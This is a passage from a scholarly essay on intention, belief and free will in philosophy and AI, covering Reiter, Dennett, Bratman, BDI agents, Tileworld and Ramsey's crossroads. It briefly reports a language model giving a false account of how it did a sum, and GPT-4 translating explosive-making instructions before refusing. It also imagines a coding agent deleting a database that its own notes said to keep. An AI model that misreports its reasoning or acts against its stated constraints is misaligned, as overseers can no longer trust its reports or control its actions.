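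Reiter called his solution simple but added "(sometimes)" in the title of his paper. The solution assumes that the designer has listed every way in which a fluent can change, so the program's predictions can be wrong if a thief uses explosives and the designer did not list them. The designer must also account for indirect effects, such as the money inside a safe moving when someone moves the safe. In simple cases the designer can work such effects into the rules in advance. For a deterministic world with a known list of causes, Reiter's approach does solve the problem that McCarthy and Hayes stated.

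Some philosophers have meant something else by "the frame problem". In "Cognitive Wheels" (1984), Daniel Dennett told a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot has a record of where the bomb is but hasn't inferred that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. Its designers build another robot that works out the consequences of its actions. This one has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is still working through other consequences when the bomb goes off. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is blown up while sorting thousands of consequences into relevant and irrelevant.

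Reiter's rules would let a program answer the question "Where will the bomb be after I pull the wagon?" with very little work. Dennett's first robot was destroyed because it didn't consider that question, and rules for answering questions don't include a way to choose which questions to ask. So Dennett's problem seems to be a different one, and Reiter's solution hardly addresses it.

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that this was a problem about reasoning in general. When people decide what to believe, anything they know might be relevant, and how well a belief fits depends on everything else they believe. In 1987 he added an example about describing change, in which every particle in the universe counts as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Switching on the refrigerator then changes a property of every particle, so it is no longer true that most actions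 change very little. Whether it is true depends on which properties the description includes, and Fodor thought nobody had a principled way to choose them.

Hayes replied in the same year that Fodor had misunderstood the frame problem. Hayes was right on the narrow point, because a designer who included fridgeons could cover all of them with one rule in Reiter's style, and the program would need to apply it only when someone asked about a particular particle. This reply does not answer Fodor's broader worry, because a person still has to choose the fluents, as someone had to choose the objects and differences for means-ends analysis. However, Fodor doubted that computation as he understood it could find what is relevant in a large body of knowledge, and language models count against that doubt. They often bring up a relevant fact that nobody has marked as relevant, without going through everything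 else first. They also miss such facts, and nobody has a general account of when they will.

### Free will in a deterministic program

McCarthy and Hayes thought that an intelligent program would give the problem of free will "an acute but concrete form". The program has to choose what to do by comparing the results of the actions it can take. It must therefore be able to prove that these alternatives are open to it, without contradicting the fact that it is deterministic.

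Their definition of "can" makes this possible. While the hospital robot is comparing routes, it has not yet computed which one it will take. It can't leave out the main lift because it won't choose that route, since the purpose of the comparison is to find out which route it will choose. An engineer with a copy of the program and its data may be able to predict the choice, but this doesn't make the comparison pointless, since the prediction is correct only because the robot will make it.

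The definition cuts an agent's output lines and supplies new signals, but leaves out what would have made the agent send them. If someone asks how you would feel after challenging a man to a duel, you may reply that it depends on how you came to do it. Perhaps the words came out as if someone else controlled your voice, or somebody gave you a drug that made you belligerent. McCarthy and Hayes therefore admitted that, for an action that will not actually occur, result(p, a, s) is only an approximation, defined in a representation of the world and not in the world itself. This hardly matters for choosing a route, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the robot itself could have chosen differently.

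In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List argues that an AI system could have free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And its beliefs, desires or intentions must make the difference to what it does. When List votes by raising his arm, his intention to vote "yes" makes the difference, because without it he would not have raised his arm, and with it he would have done so even if his neurons had been in a slightly different state. The same test for an AI system is whether its actions vary with its goals and representations or only with details of the underlying algorithm.

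List argues that an agent running a deterministic algorithm can still have alternative possibilities, because what is possible depends on the level of description. At the level of the hardware, the machine's exact state allows only one next step. A description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves out most of this detail, so many exact states fit it. If these states lead to different actions, more than one action is possible at this level. In the example of the three automata, if we say only that automaton 1 is running and leave out its state, it may send a 1 or a 2, although each exact state allows only one of these.

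A critic will say that this confuses being open with being described vaguely. List replies that the higher level is legitimate if it gives the best explanation of the system, just as economists explain what people buy by their preferences rather than their neurons. This is a fair defence of explanations in terms of choice, but it doesn't fully answer the critic. List never orders alcohol in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, yet he insists that he could do otherwise each time. If a description of him as an agent includes his firm preference, it may leave only one action possible even at that level. He then seems to need a different sense of "could", perhaps one closer to McCarthy and Hayes's, in which an option counts as possible before the agent's preference is taken into account.

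List denies free will to thermostats and simple chess computers because one can explain them at least as well without mentioning choice. This is convincing for thermostats but less so for chess computers. A chess computer follows a deterministic rule from each position to the next, but nobody could write out that rule position by position. In practice, we say that the machine picks the move that scores best on its objective, which already looks like a description of choosing. List mentions this objection in a footnote but keeps his verdict. If a system has free will when other explanations of it are practically infeasible, as he suggests for very complex AI systems, a strong chess program has a better claim to free will than he allows.

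Free will in List's sense doesn't require consciousness and is not enough for moral responsibility. He thinks great apes probably have it, but holding someone responsible also requires that they can think in moral terms. A hospital robot that chose the slow lift and delivered the medicine late might therefore have had a genuine alternative, in List's sense, without deserving blame for the delay.

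## Acting for a reason and keeping to an intention

The hospital robot's gripper may open because the robot is putting the medicine down or because its battery has failed. The box can land in the same place either way, but only putting it down is an action. Philosophers usually explain this difference by the agent's reasons or intentions. Engineers adopted one of these explanations, by the American philosopher Michael Bratman, and credited him in print, which makes it one of the best-documented examples of philosophy's influence on AI.

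### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe proposed that people act intentionally when the question "Why?" applies to what they do, in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. A man asked "Why are you sawing my plank?" may answer "To make a shelf". He rejects the question if he says "I didn't realise that it was your plank" or "My arm jerked", but not if he says "No particular reason". Anscombe compared this last reply to saying "None" when asked how much money one has in one's pocket, which still answers the question.

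Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water into the tank of a house. He knows that someone has poisoned the water, and he wants the people in the house dead. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people. For Anscombe this is one action with four descriptions, ordered from means to end by the answers to "Why?" The pump also clicks, but he isn't making the noise for any purpose. The same movement can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another.

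People also speak of intending to do something next week, before they have begun to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main task of a philosophy of intention is to find what unites such plans with intentional action and with the further intention behind an action. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" simply had several meanings, and she began with actions already under way.

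Anscombe's "Why?" test is hard to apply to a machine. A language model will answer almost any "Why?", but Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had done a sum by the method taught in school when it had used a different one. Anscombe could rely on people generally knowing what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. If a machine can answer without such knowledge, its answer doesn't show that it acted for the reason it gives.

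### Davidson's causal account

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a reason for an action consists of a desire, in a very broad sense, and a belief that the action will serve it. The desire and belief justify the action by showing what the agent saw in it, and they also cause it.

Davidson's main argument concerns the word "because". Suppose the woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry and also wants to return the umbrella to a friend she is meeting. Both desires justify taking it equally well, but she may have taken it only because she wanted to stay dry. Justification therefore can't explain why one desire was her reason and the other wasn't. Davidson's explanation is that only the desire to stay dry caused her to take the umbrella. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another explanation, and he did not think they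 had one.

This account suits designers, who can often check what caused a program's output. Suppose the hospital robot's memory contains two facts in favour of the service lift: the main lift is out of order, and the service lift is closer to the ward. An engineer can delete one fact, run the program again and see whether the robot still takes the same route. This test works less well if either fact alone would have been enough, because deleting just one then changes nothing.

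### The nervous climber

Davidson himself published the best-known counterexample, in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hands shake, and he loosens his grip. They justify letting go, at least from his own point of view, and they caused it. But he did not let go intentionally, and perhaps he did not act at all.

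Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Such cases show that a desire and a belief must cause an action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what that way was. One popular proposal is that the agent's attitudes must keep guiding the movement. If the rope had been wound twice round his wrist, a climber who meant to let go would have unwound it, while a nervous one would only have shaken. William James noticed the same flexibility in Romeo. The proposal handles the climber case well.

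It deals less well with Christopher Peacocke's example, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and stimulates his nerves to produce the movements he intends. The movements would change if the intentions did, but Peacocke denied that the man performs them, because another person's decision to cooperate comes between the intentions and the movements.

An engineer can often rule out deviant causal chains by specifying how a decision must lead to movement. Suppose the hospital robot computes a plan to release the box, the computation overloads the power supply, and the gripper opens. The log would show a goal, a suitable belief and the desired result, but no command reaching the gripper. The engineer would call this a fault, perhaps without recognising it as Davidson's problem. This solution works only if a designer has specified the route in advance. When a network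 learns its behaviour in training, nobody has specified which path from input to movement is the right one.

### Bratman on planning

Davidson (1963) treated intending as a matter of having suitable desires and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) objected that people are planners who often settle in advance what they will do, sometimes when two options attract them equally. A driver who likes two routes to work equally well can decide on one the night before, and she then has an intention even though her desires are still evenly balanced.

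In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman developed this into a theory of what intentions do that ordinary desires don't. Intentions resist reconsideration, so the driver doesn't start comparing the routes again at breakfast. They pose further problems about means, such as whether to buy petrol first. They also rule out conflicting options, such as promising to collect a colleague who lives on the other route. Someone can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper this afternoon, knowing that there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

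Bratman uses this requirement of consistency to argue that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines an ambidextrous man playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that both shut down if both targets are about to be hit. The man knows this, but he also knows that trying for both improves his chances of hitting one. He hits the left target by skill, and so intentionally. If he therefore intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the right one, because his attitude to the two was the same. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not both carry out, which would violate the requirement, yet his strategy is sensible. Bratman still holds that someone who hits a target intentionally must intend something, though not necessarily to hit it.

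A robot in a hurry might do something similar by calling both lifts and taking whichever comes first. A designer who records "take the main lift" and "take the service lift" as two intentions, and forbids inconsistent intentions, rules out this good strategy. The robot should instead intend to call both lifts and take one.

Other philosophers, including David Velleman and Michael Ridge, have replied that an intention may still be a special combination of beliefs and desires. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that whether they are right has little or no importance for a designer, because intentions play a different role from mere desires, and this is reason enough to represent them separately in a program, whatever they are made of. That seems right. A programmer may similarly store a timetable separately from a list of wishes, although both are strings of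 bits.

### Two bombers

Bratman tested his theory on two cases that philosophers use to discuss the ethics of war. Terror Bomber drops bombs to kill children and so demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door and having taken their deaths seriously into account. Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means, while for Strategic Bomber they are "only an expected side effect", in Bratman's words as quoted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*.

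Both men expect the same deaths, but they would act differently. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when they are in school. If moving troops would make the enemy evacuate the school, he has to reject the move because it conflicts with his plan, while Strategic Bomber can go ahead with it. And if the children leave for another building, Terror Bomber will change his target, while Strategic Bomber will still fly to the factory. Whether this difference also matters morally is a separate and much disputed question.

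### An architecture that saves thinking

Bratman himself wrote the first engineering version of the theory, *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), with Israel and Pollack, two researchers from SRI International. The paper starts from the fact that deliberation takes time and that the world can change in the meantime. Decision theory, in its usual form, describes an agent that chooses the option with the highest expected value from a given list. An agent that did this afresh at every moment might never act. Planning programs had the opposite weakness, because most were designed as if the world would not change until the plan was ready.

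In the architecture they proposed, existing plans reduce how much the agent has to think. Plans are partial at first, so someone who has decided to buy a book may leave open whether to pay in cash or by card. The plan then gives the means-end reasoner, one of the architecture's components, a definite problem to work on. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, so the agent never has to weigh them. The filter must require much less computation than deliberation, even if it sometimes blocks or admits the wrong options.

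An agent that always discarded options that conflict with its intentions would be stuck with its mistakes. Bratman and colleagues therefore added a filter override, a list of conditions under which the agent reopens a decision. They call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider and bold when it carries on regardless. Thomason gives the example of a man who reconsiders visiting his stockbroker when he finds on the way that the office is on the 22nd floor, because he strongly dislikes lifts and feels tired.

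They illustrate the drawbacks with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a dead screen and brings a new picture tube.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Whether it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders at length and repairs it | No, because the small gain doesn't cover the time |
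| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, because she ends up where she started |
| A spare tube, worse than hers, is lying nearby | Uses her own without comparing them | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and a comparison would be easy | Uses her own without comparing them | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but a comparison would hold up important work | Uses her own without comparing them | Yes |

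No override can get all six cases right, because that would require Rosie to know the result of deliberating before she started. If tubes are expensive, it may be best for Rosie to always reconsider when a cheaper repair turns up, even though she will sometimes waste time. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent that deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well skip deliberating and adopt the new option.

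### Persistent goals

Bratman and colleagues left most of the details open. Philip Cohen and Michael Georgeff, two of the members of Stanford's Rational Agency Project they thanked in their acknowledgements, went on to develop the idea.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, formalize when an agent may give up a goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p if it wants p to become true, believes that p is not yet true, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. It intends an action if it has a persistent goal of doing that action, believing just beforehand that it is about to do it. This belief condition excludes accidents. If a robot had a persistent goal of dropping a box, but dropped it only because its battery failed, it would not have done what it intended.

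Cohen and Levesque set out to capture the three roles that Bratman gave intentions. But they defined intention in terms of beliefs, goals and the passage of time, whereas Bratman had argued that it could not be reduced to beliefs and desires.

The basic definition makes an agent too persistent. A robot with a persistent goal of delivering medicine would keep trying after the patient had gone home, because the delivery would still be possible. Cohen and Levesque therefore also defined goals that depend on a further condition, such as the patient still needing the medicine. This works if the designer thinks of the right condition, but listing such conditions leaves endless exceptions, as it does for a successful telephone call.

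They also wanted to separate intended results from foreseen side effects. Strategic Bomber expects that destroying the factory will kill the children in the school. If he came to believe that the school was far enough away, he would not try to kill them, so their deaths are not a persistent goal of his. This reasoning fails if he can never lose the belief that destroying the factory would kill the children. Their deaths would then count as a persistent goal, but it seems wrong that certainty about a side effect should make it intended.

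### The control loop

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, tried to connect this theory with working software. They write that the BDI (belief, desire and intention) architecture "draws its inspiration from the philosophical theories of Bratman", and in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) they had already called his case for the distinct role of intentions convincing. The influence did not run only from philosophy to software, or come only from Bratman's 1987 book. Georgeff and Amy Lansky described their Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first BDI programs, a year before the book appeared, although Bratman had been publishing papers on the subject since 1981.

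Rao and Georgeff argued that a system in a changing world needs beliefs, desires and intentions. It needs beliefs because no single sensor reading covers the whole situation, and desires because it has several objectives, which may conflict. It needs stored intentions so that it can carry on without choosing again after every change, but stop if something important changes. Of the two standard ways of handling change, decision theory requires a new choice each time, which takes too long, and an ordinary program runs to the end whatever happens.

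Their program repeats the following steps:

1. Read the queue of events and generate options.
2. Deliberate and select some of the options.
3. Add these to the intentions.
4. Carry out a basic action if an intention calls for one now.
5. Add new events from outside to the queue.
6. Drop desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop desires and intentions that have become impossible.

Suppose someone orders medicine for the fourth floor while the main lift is out of order. The hospital robot might go through the loop like this:

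| Cycle | Options and decision | Action | News during the cycle | Intentions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts the delivery, by the service lift | Rolls down the corridor | The main lift is working again | None |
| 2 | Considers the main lift but keeps to its route, as it is nearly at the service lift | Rolls on | The service lift has broken down | Taking the service lift |
| 3 | Needs another means of delivery and adopts the main lift | Turns back | None | None |
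| Last | No new options | Hands over the box | The nurse confirms receipt | Delivering the medicine |

When the service lift breaks down, the robot gives up that means but still intends to deliver the medicine, so it doesn't have to decide again whether to do so. With a compatibility filter, it would also not have spent time considering the main lift in cycle 2. The robot could have avoided the breakdown by switching lifts, so that time would have been well spent, but it had no way of knowing that.

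How the robot reacts also depends on its type of commitment. A blindly committed robot, in Rao and Georgeff's terms, rejects any belief that conflicts with its intention, so it would wait in front of the broken lift. A single-minded robot accepts the new belief and drops the intention. An open-minded robot also drops intentions when its desires change, such as when the ward cancels the order. Rao and Georgeff did not think any of these types was correct for every purpose and left the choice to the designer.

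The loop is still an idealisation, because working out everything that follows from a set of beliefs may never finish. Rao and Georgeff's practical systems stored only simple facts about the present and chose from plans that people had written in advance. Each plan specified the event that triggered it and the circumstances in which it could be used. This made the systems faster but removed most of the reasoning from ends to means, which the General Problem Solver had carried out from scratch.

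One such system, OASIS, was being tested at Sydney airport in 1995 with live radar data. It had an agent for each arriving aircraft and several others for the airport as a whole, up to 70 or 80 in total. The agent that put the aircraft in order was single-minded. It kept to a landing sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind did not make it start again, even if another sequence would now have been slightly better. In a related system that simulated air combat, replacing Fortran rules with plans cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. This is good evidence that the words "belief", "desire" and "intention" helped people organise large programs, but it has no bearing on what human intentions are.

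### Bold and cautious agents in an experiment

Bratman's claim about reconsidering intentions can be tested on machines. He thought that people seldom reflect on whether to reconsider, and that not reconsidering is rational if it comes from habits that are reasonable to have. Whether a habit is reasonable depends largely on its consequences, which should vary with the environment.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured how an agent's commitment to its plans affects its performance. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had introduced the year before. Holes worth different numbers of points appear and disappear on the grid, and an agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. As Cariani describes the experiments, a cautious agent reconsidered its plan at every clock tick,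 an intermediate one after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold one only after completing its plan. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and scored each agent by the share of the available points it won.

Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, but worse when it changed very fast. For example, suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one tick and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 ticks, while a cautious agent that plans before every step needs 30. But if the hole disappears after five ticks, the bold agent keeps walking to where it was for another seven, while the cautious one finds out the next time it plans.

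Planning time also affected the results. When Kinny and Georgeff made planning faster, cautious agents lost much of their disadvantage. If planning took no time in the example above, both agents would arrive after ten ticks, and caution would cause no delay. Kinny and Georgeff also tried bold agents that reconsidered when they noticed a particular event, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. These agents kept most of the benefit of commitment without walking to holes that no longer existed.

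The results support a conditional version of Bratman's claim, that keeping to a plan helps if an agent thinks slowly compared with how fast the world changes. They don't show that intentions are a separate kind of mental state, since an agent can keep to a plan with only a stored route and a rule about when to compute another. The test was easy in one respect, because Tileworld agents are given the position and value of every hole. Bratman later suggested that judging habits of reconsideration purely by their results might be better suited to designing machines than to a theory of human rationality.

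Cariani, who would rather call the bold agents "stubborn", objects that a sensible agent should respond to what has changed and not to the passage of time. Pollack and Ringuette's own agent reconsidered when a new hole was worth more than its current target by a set number of points. This rule takes little computation, but it works only where options are scored in points. A more general rule would compare how desirable the two options are overall, but that comparison is most of the work of deliberation, so the agent would save little. Cariani's solution is to reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no computation. For the hospital robot, this might be the distance to a lift. This is a sensible compromise, but a designer still has to choose respects that are a fair guide to how good the option is in other ways. A robot that reconsidered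 for every nearer lift would do badly if the nearer lifts were usually full.

### Intention as a pattern of causes

BDI programs have a place in memory labelled "intentions", but systems that learn from data usually don't, so intention has to be defined differently for them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants intending to make them grow, because not watering them would be just as good for her if they were certain to grow anyway.

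In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire gives him 6 and doing nothing gives him 0. If the money were guaranteed, doing nothing would give him 10, which is at least as good as 6, so he intends to get the money. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed, doing nothing would still give him 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. The same calculation distinguishes the two bombers. If the children were certain to die anyway, Terror Bomber could stay at home, but Strategic Bomber would still have to destroy the factory.

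People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to pay less tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 10 to her and the gift costs 12, so that giving leaves her with 18. If she were guaranteed one of the benefits even without giving, not giving would be worth only 10, and she would still give. Not giving becomes the better choice, worth 20, once any two are guaranteed. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would make another action at least as good if they were guaranteed, and count every outcome in such a set as intended. All three benefits therefore count as intended, but the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives and doesn't care about, does not.

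This is ingenious but sensitive to small changes in the numbers. Suppose Alice mildly enjoys the newsletter, so that it is worth 1 to her, and the gift costs 10. Giving then leaves her with 21. Two of the main benefits come to 20, which is just too little, but two of them and the newsletter come to 21. The newsletter is therefore in one of the smallest sets, so on this account she intends to receive it. If the gift costs 12, she doesn't. It is hard to believe that a small change in price could turn a pleasant side effect into one of her reasons for giving.

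The full definition compares an agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative. It requires that

expected value of the actual policy ≤ expected value of the alternative, with the chosen outcomes fixed as the actual policy would have made them.

An intention also specifies the circumstances in which the outcomes are fixed. A spy who signals to guide enemy submarines into a minefield intends them to go there if they receive the signal. If the signal is lost and they sail into the minefield by chance, he has not intentionally caused this.

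Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a standard case of a deviant chain. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. They say the killing was not intentional because Louis did not know who the pedestrian was. The conclusion is right, but the explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. Suppose Louis had recognised his uncle a moment before his hands began to shake. He would then have known that killing the pedestrian served his purpose, but he would still not have done it intentionally. The definition gives this answer only if we have already decided that the swerve was not one of Louis's choices. It explains what an agent is aiming at in choosing an action, but it relies on a prior distinction between actions and mere movements.

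### Inferring intentions from behaviour

An observer usually can't look up an agent's beliefs and values, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. On this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome guaranteed. They prove that this agrees with the definition based on beliefs and values if the agent always chooses the best policy, however the world changes, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

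They demonstrated the method on GPT-4. When a user reported symptoms of a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Under the definition, this means GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. They also instructed it to make the user say "banana". It stopped giving hints when the user had already mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys. It changed tactics once the user had said "monkey".

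The method is less convincing in their last example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Since its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, GPT-4 had apparently intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the extra sentence named the explosive, or that this sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. The same could be true in the ambulance example, since any added sentence may change how a language model interprets the rest of the request.

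Committed agents cause a different problem. If an observer fills a hole while a bold Tileworld agent is on its way there, the agent keeps walking. The observer might conclude that the agent never intended to fill the hole, although the agent is keeping to that intention more stubbornly than a cautious agent would. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes an agent that always makes the best choice, while Bratman's theory was about agents that can't.

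Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures evidence of intention by degrees, with the aim of settling responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. The method uses two numbers. Agency is how much the system could affect the chance of an event, that is, the highest chance it could have given the event minus the lowest. The intention quotient is how far its actual behaviour went towards the highest:

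(actual chance − lowest chance) / (highest chance − lowest chance)

Suppose a self-driving car could have made the chance of hitting a pedestrian as low as 5 per cent or as high as 85 per cent, and its driving made the chance 77 per cent. Its agency was 0.85 − 0.05, or 0.8, and its intention quotient was (0.77 − 0.05) / 0.8, or 0.9. On an icy road where the chance was between 60 and 64 per cent whatever the car did, a high quotient would mean very little. In such a case, the analysis can generate similar situations in which the car had more influence and examine how it would have behaved.

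The quotient helps to distinguish an accident from behaviour that consistently makes harm likely, but it doesn't separate intended harm from foreseen harm. If destroying the factory is bound to kill the children, Strategic Bomber's quotient for their deaths is as high as Terror Bomber's. A badly designed car that brakes too late may also get a high quotient without aiming at anyone. This may not matter much to a court deciding whether the manufacturer is at fault, but it matters if the question is what the car was trying to do.

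### Explicit intentions for language models

Some developers now combine language models with the older BDI architecture, so that they can read the agent's intentions instead of inferring them. ChatBDI, which Andrea Gatti, Viviana Mascardi and Angelo Ferrando presented in 2025, uses a language model to translate between what people write and the formal messages of BDI agents. The BDI program still stores the beliefs and chooses the plans, so an engineer can check why the agent acted. But the agent can follow only the plans someone has given it, and a mistranslated message can leave it with a false belief.

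In another project that year, Sara Zuppiroli and colleagues wrote a formal vocabulary for beliefs, desires and intentions and gave it to language models to help them reason more consistently about these states. Many coding agents have a less formal version of this. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can keep a to-do list and update it as it works. The list is a partial plan in Bratman's sense, because an entry such as "fix the login page" doesn't specify how to do it.

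An entry on such a list has the right form for an intention, but a language model receives the list only as more text, whereas the program in Rao and Georgeff's loop is built to act on its intentions. The model may follow the entry, lose it during a long task or overwrite it. A developer can use Bratman's three roles to test whether the entry works as an intention. After the agent puts "keep the old database" on its list, the developer can offer it a faster method that requires deleting the database. If the entry works as an intention, the agent should reject the method or openly reconsider the entry, and it should look for another way to do the job. If the agent deletes the database and leaves the entry on the list, the entry was not working as an intention.

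## Belief as readiness to act

One can test a belief in much the same way as an intention. Suppose the coding agent's notes also contain the line "the old database holds the only copy of the patient records", and its task requires it to keep those records. If the agent deletes the database without copying it first, it hardly believed that line. This test assumes that an agent's beliefs show in what it is prepared to do. On an older view, an idea counts as a belief because of how it feels to the person who has it.

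### Conviction and habit

In *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked what distinguishes believing a statement from merely understanding it. If a companion tells him that Caesar died in his bed, Hume forms the same ideas as his companion but does not believe them. He concluded that belief is a different way of conceiving the same ideas, rather than an additional idea. When two people read the same book, one as fiction and the other as true history, the second conceives the events in a livelier way. Hume defined belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression", but admitted that he could hardly find words for the feeling he meant.

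Liveliness is a poor guide to belief, because a gripping novel can make a murder more vivid than any court report, yet its readers don't call the police. Hume wrote that belief makes ideas "the governing principles of all our actions", but he treated this as an effect of the feeling. The Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain made it part of the definition of belief, holding in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions" (Engel, 2005, *Belief as a Disposition to Act*). The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce heard friends discuss this definition and later described pragmatism, the movement he founded, as hardly more than a corollary of it.

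Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), describes a passenger on a horse-drawn tram who finds a five-cent nickel and five coppers in his purse. He hesitates over which to pay with, then decides. Peirce calls the hesitation doubt and the decision belief, though he admits the words are too strong for so small a matter. A belief ends the doubt and establishes a rule of action, or habit. If two beliefs would lead to the same actions in every possible circumstance, they are one belief, however different they feel, just as a tune played in another key is still the same tune.

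But many habits aren't beliefs. In a later manuscript, which Engel quotes, Peirce compares the habit of putting the left leg into one's trousers first with the belief that fire is dangerous. Someone who imagines getting dressed probably won't think about which leg goes first, whereas someone who imagines a fire breaking out will also imagine jumping back. By imagining the fire, they can also decide what they would do, and this will affect what they do in a real one. A robot that merely swerved away from the main lift would have something like the trouser habit. If it also avoided the lift in routes it was only considering, it would come closer to having a belief.

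### Russell's objections and the lump of arsenic

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell examined the theory that to believe something is to have an idea that causes action. "Suppose there were a tiger in the street" and "There is a tiger in the street" may call up the same images, but only the second is likely to make anyone run. Russell found the theory suggestive but rejected it for two reasons. First, people believe many things without acting on them, for instance when they recall that Charles I lost his head. Second, if believing and supposing have different effects, they must already differ in themselves, because the same cause would have the same effect. Russell concluded that a belief includes a special feeling.

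The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey answered Russell in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, did not publish. It appeared in 1931, the year after he died. Ramsey thought Russell's first objection missed the point. A lump of arsenic is poisonous even if it never kills anybody, because it would kill anyone who ate it. Likewise, a belief need only be something that would lead to action in suitable circumstances.

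This is slightly unfair to Russell, whose objection concerned active thoughts, which he had distinguished from the lasting disposition to believe something. But the arsenic comparison covers active thoughts too. In one of Russell's examples, he accepts an invitation to become King of Georgia, but at the travel agent's he remembers what happened to Charles I and doesn't buy a ticket. The same thought usually has no such effect, but it could in other circumstances.

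Ramsey accepted the second objection. He agreed that beliefs must differ from mere suppositions in some way besides their effects, but he thought we could know little about this difference and still study the effects, which are easier to observe and matter more. He compared this to studying electricity without knowing what it was. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, points out that James Clerk Maxwell regarded that ignorance as a gap in his own theory of electricity, and says that Ramsey should have done the same for belief. The criticism seems right for psychology, but a robot's designer has to decide what the inner difference will be.

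Ramsey also argued against measuring belief by feeling. People feel almost nothing about what they take for granted, such as that the floor will hold, yet these are among their firmest beliefs.

### The crossroads

If belief is readiness to act, the strength of a belief should be how prepared someone is to act on it. Ramsey imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right. He sets off along it, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask for directions. The surer he is of his road, the shorter the distance he will walk to ask.

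Let r be the value to him of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one and f(d) the cost of walking a distance d to ask. The person in the field certainly knows the way. If p is the traveller's degree of belief that he is on the right road, his two options are worth:

- Carrying on: p × r + (1 − p) × w
- Asking first: r − f(d)

Each of these is an expected value. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the degree of belief that it will come about, and adds the results. At the greatest distance the traveller is willing to walk, the two options are equally good, so f(d) = (1 − p)(r − w), and therefore:

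p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w)

Suppose r is 10, w is 0 and the longest walk he would accept has a disadvantage of 3. Then p = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Ramsey explained the result by imagining that the traveller faces the same choice many times. If he carries on ten times and is right seven times, he gets 70 in all. If he asks ten times, he arrives at the right place every time but loses 3 each time for the walk, so he also gets 70.

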